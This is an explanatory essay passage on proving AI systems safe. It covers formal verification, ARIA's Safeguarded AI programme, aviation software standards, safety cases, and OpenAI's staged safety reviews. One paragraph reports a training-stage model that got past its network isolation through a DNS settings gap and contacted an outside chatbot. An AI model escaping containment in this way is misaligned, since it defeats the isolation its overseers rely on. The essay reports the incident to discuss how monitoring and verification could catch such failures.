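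When another commenter asked whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro replied that the focus was on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That goal is more achievable than some in the 2023 paper, which also discusses proving that an AI system never lies. But even infrastructure has physical weaknesses that a proof can miss. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row, but a proof about the software usually assumes that stored data stay the same.

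Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the problem of complexity in three ways. First, a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a proof shows that an agent always meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. The agent then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

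If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is 99.9%. But the proof can't show that $\varepsilon$ is that small. By the $3/n$ rule, showing it from tests alone would take about three million independent steps without a model error.

Their second response is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the system only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a guarantee needs a model that people can audit and that is right about everything the agent might do. Their third response is more convincing. Every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model means writing them down, so engineers can look for the false ones.

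### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. Its first part was to develop mathematical tools, its second to develop the machine learning, and its third to try the results in industry. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for the second part. It also widened the first part, which had focused on controlling physical machines, to include verifying software and hardware.

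ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI and names cybersecurity as the main application. Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified results. As evidence of agents' abilities, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. In August 2026, ARIA was inviting applications for a few more projects.

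The programme has therefore moved towards software and chips, where verification already has a good record. ARIA dropped the machine learning part of the original plan before choosing a team to try it, so it hasn't shown that the plan was impossible.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues had already argued for combining the two approaches in a 2025 position paper on trustworthy AI agents. They propose that language models help write specifications and proofs, while formal tools check what the models produce. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered the code and the proof the two hardest parts to produce. Now that agents can write millions of lines of checked proof, the effort of producing proofs is a much weaker objection to requiring them for software with clear rules. Making proofs easier to produce does little to address Dickson's main objection, which is to the world model.

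In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software but said it was no substitute for work on AI safety. A bank can reasonably demand a proof that the code checking an agent's payments never approves one above a set limit, but that proof wouldn't show that the agent chose a sensible supplier.

### How aviation divides the work

Aviation regulators apply their limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours separately to each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner. They derived the figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the permitted risk equally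 among them:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

Since nobody can run billions of hours of test flights, manufacturers have to argue from the design that an aircraft is safe. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. Suppose service records show that a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If an aircraft needs only one of its two pumps, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers then look for anything that could disable both pumps at once, such as a fire near both sets of pipes.

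This argument doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same program have the same bugs. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore sets objectives for how developers write and check the code instead of requiring them to calculate a failure probability. The most critical programs have 71 objectives. For example, tests must cover every requirement and show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. Nobody has proved that meeting these objectives reduces the failure rate to one in a billion hours. Much of the confidence in them comes from the good record of software developed this way.

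DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and developers must justify each assumption. If they prove something about the source code, they must also show that it remains true of the compiled program. They must still run some tests on the type of computer the aircraft uses, because a proof can't establish that the hardware matches its description. Airbus has used proofs instead of tests to check small pieces of code in some of its flight software.

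Neither tests nor proofs protect against a wrong assumption about people. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software worked as designed, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it had not classified this failure as catastrophic.

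### Safety cases

A regulator could require a safety case instead of a proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, which can include proofs.

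Suppose the hospital wants to show that its delivery robot won't injure people in a corridor. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot and a person can together cover at most 1.5 metres in that time. Engineers can therefore prove that if the robot brakes whenever it detects someone 1.5 metres away, it will stop before they meet.

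The proof assumes that the scanner detects the person, which the hospital has to test. If the scanner detects a person in every one of 3,000 trials, the hospital can claim a miss rate of at most about one in 1,000. With 40 people a day crossing the robot's path, that could still mean about 15 misses a year, so the safety case is not yet good enough, even though the proof is valid. The hospital could add a soft bumper that cuts the power on contact, and use records from other hospitals to check that such bumpers still work after a year of use. It would also have to review the case whenever it changed the scanner or the robot's speed.

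*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether AI companies comply with future regulations. It also calls for independent organisations that can review these safety cases. Outside review matters because a company that writes its own case can leave out unfavourable evidence.

OpenAI has begun to develop safety cases for its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Under its initial guidelines, a case should cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

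In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a review at each stage of a model's use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and again before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

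The evidence comes mostly from tests and monitoring, not from theorems about the model, and it differs by stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Before public release, the model undergoes further tests, with outside testers for the most capable models.

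A proof might have helped in an incident in September. A model in training that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. "No message leaves this network" is a short specification, and engineers can prove such properties of a network's settings. But a proof would have revealed the gap only if the engineers had counted address lookups as messages when they modeled the network.

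### Doing no harm and finishing the task

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target applies to catastrophes. A flight that turns back because of a warning light doesn't count against the target, even though the passengers don't reach their destination. Airlines separately measure how many flights leave without a technical delay, and about 99% is normal. A 1% delay rate is acceptable because delays rarely hurt anyone.

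Proposals for guaranteed safe AI sometimes combine these demands. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for all the most important requirements of correct behaviour. One of their examples is a household robot that is specified to clean rooms and fetch things as well as to avoid harming anyone.

The two demands need different assumptions about people. Where human behaviour is too complex to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a range of possible behaviour in the world model and proving that the specification holds for all of it. This works well for the hospital robot's brakes, because the robot stops in time whatever people do, as long as they move slower than 2 metres per second. But in the same model a nurse can block the lift all night, so a proof of delivery would still have to assume that the lift eventually becomes free.

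Some agents can't avoid harm just by stopping. An aircraft in flight has to land, and a surgical robot can't switch itself off mid-operation. For these agents, a proof that they do no harm must show that they can always reach a safe state in time, such as a landing or a handover to a surgeon.

A delivery robot can usually stop safely, so a regulator could require a proof that it brakes in time, along with tests of its scanner. The hospital could then decide whether a robot that delivers 56% of its parcels is worth having.
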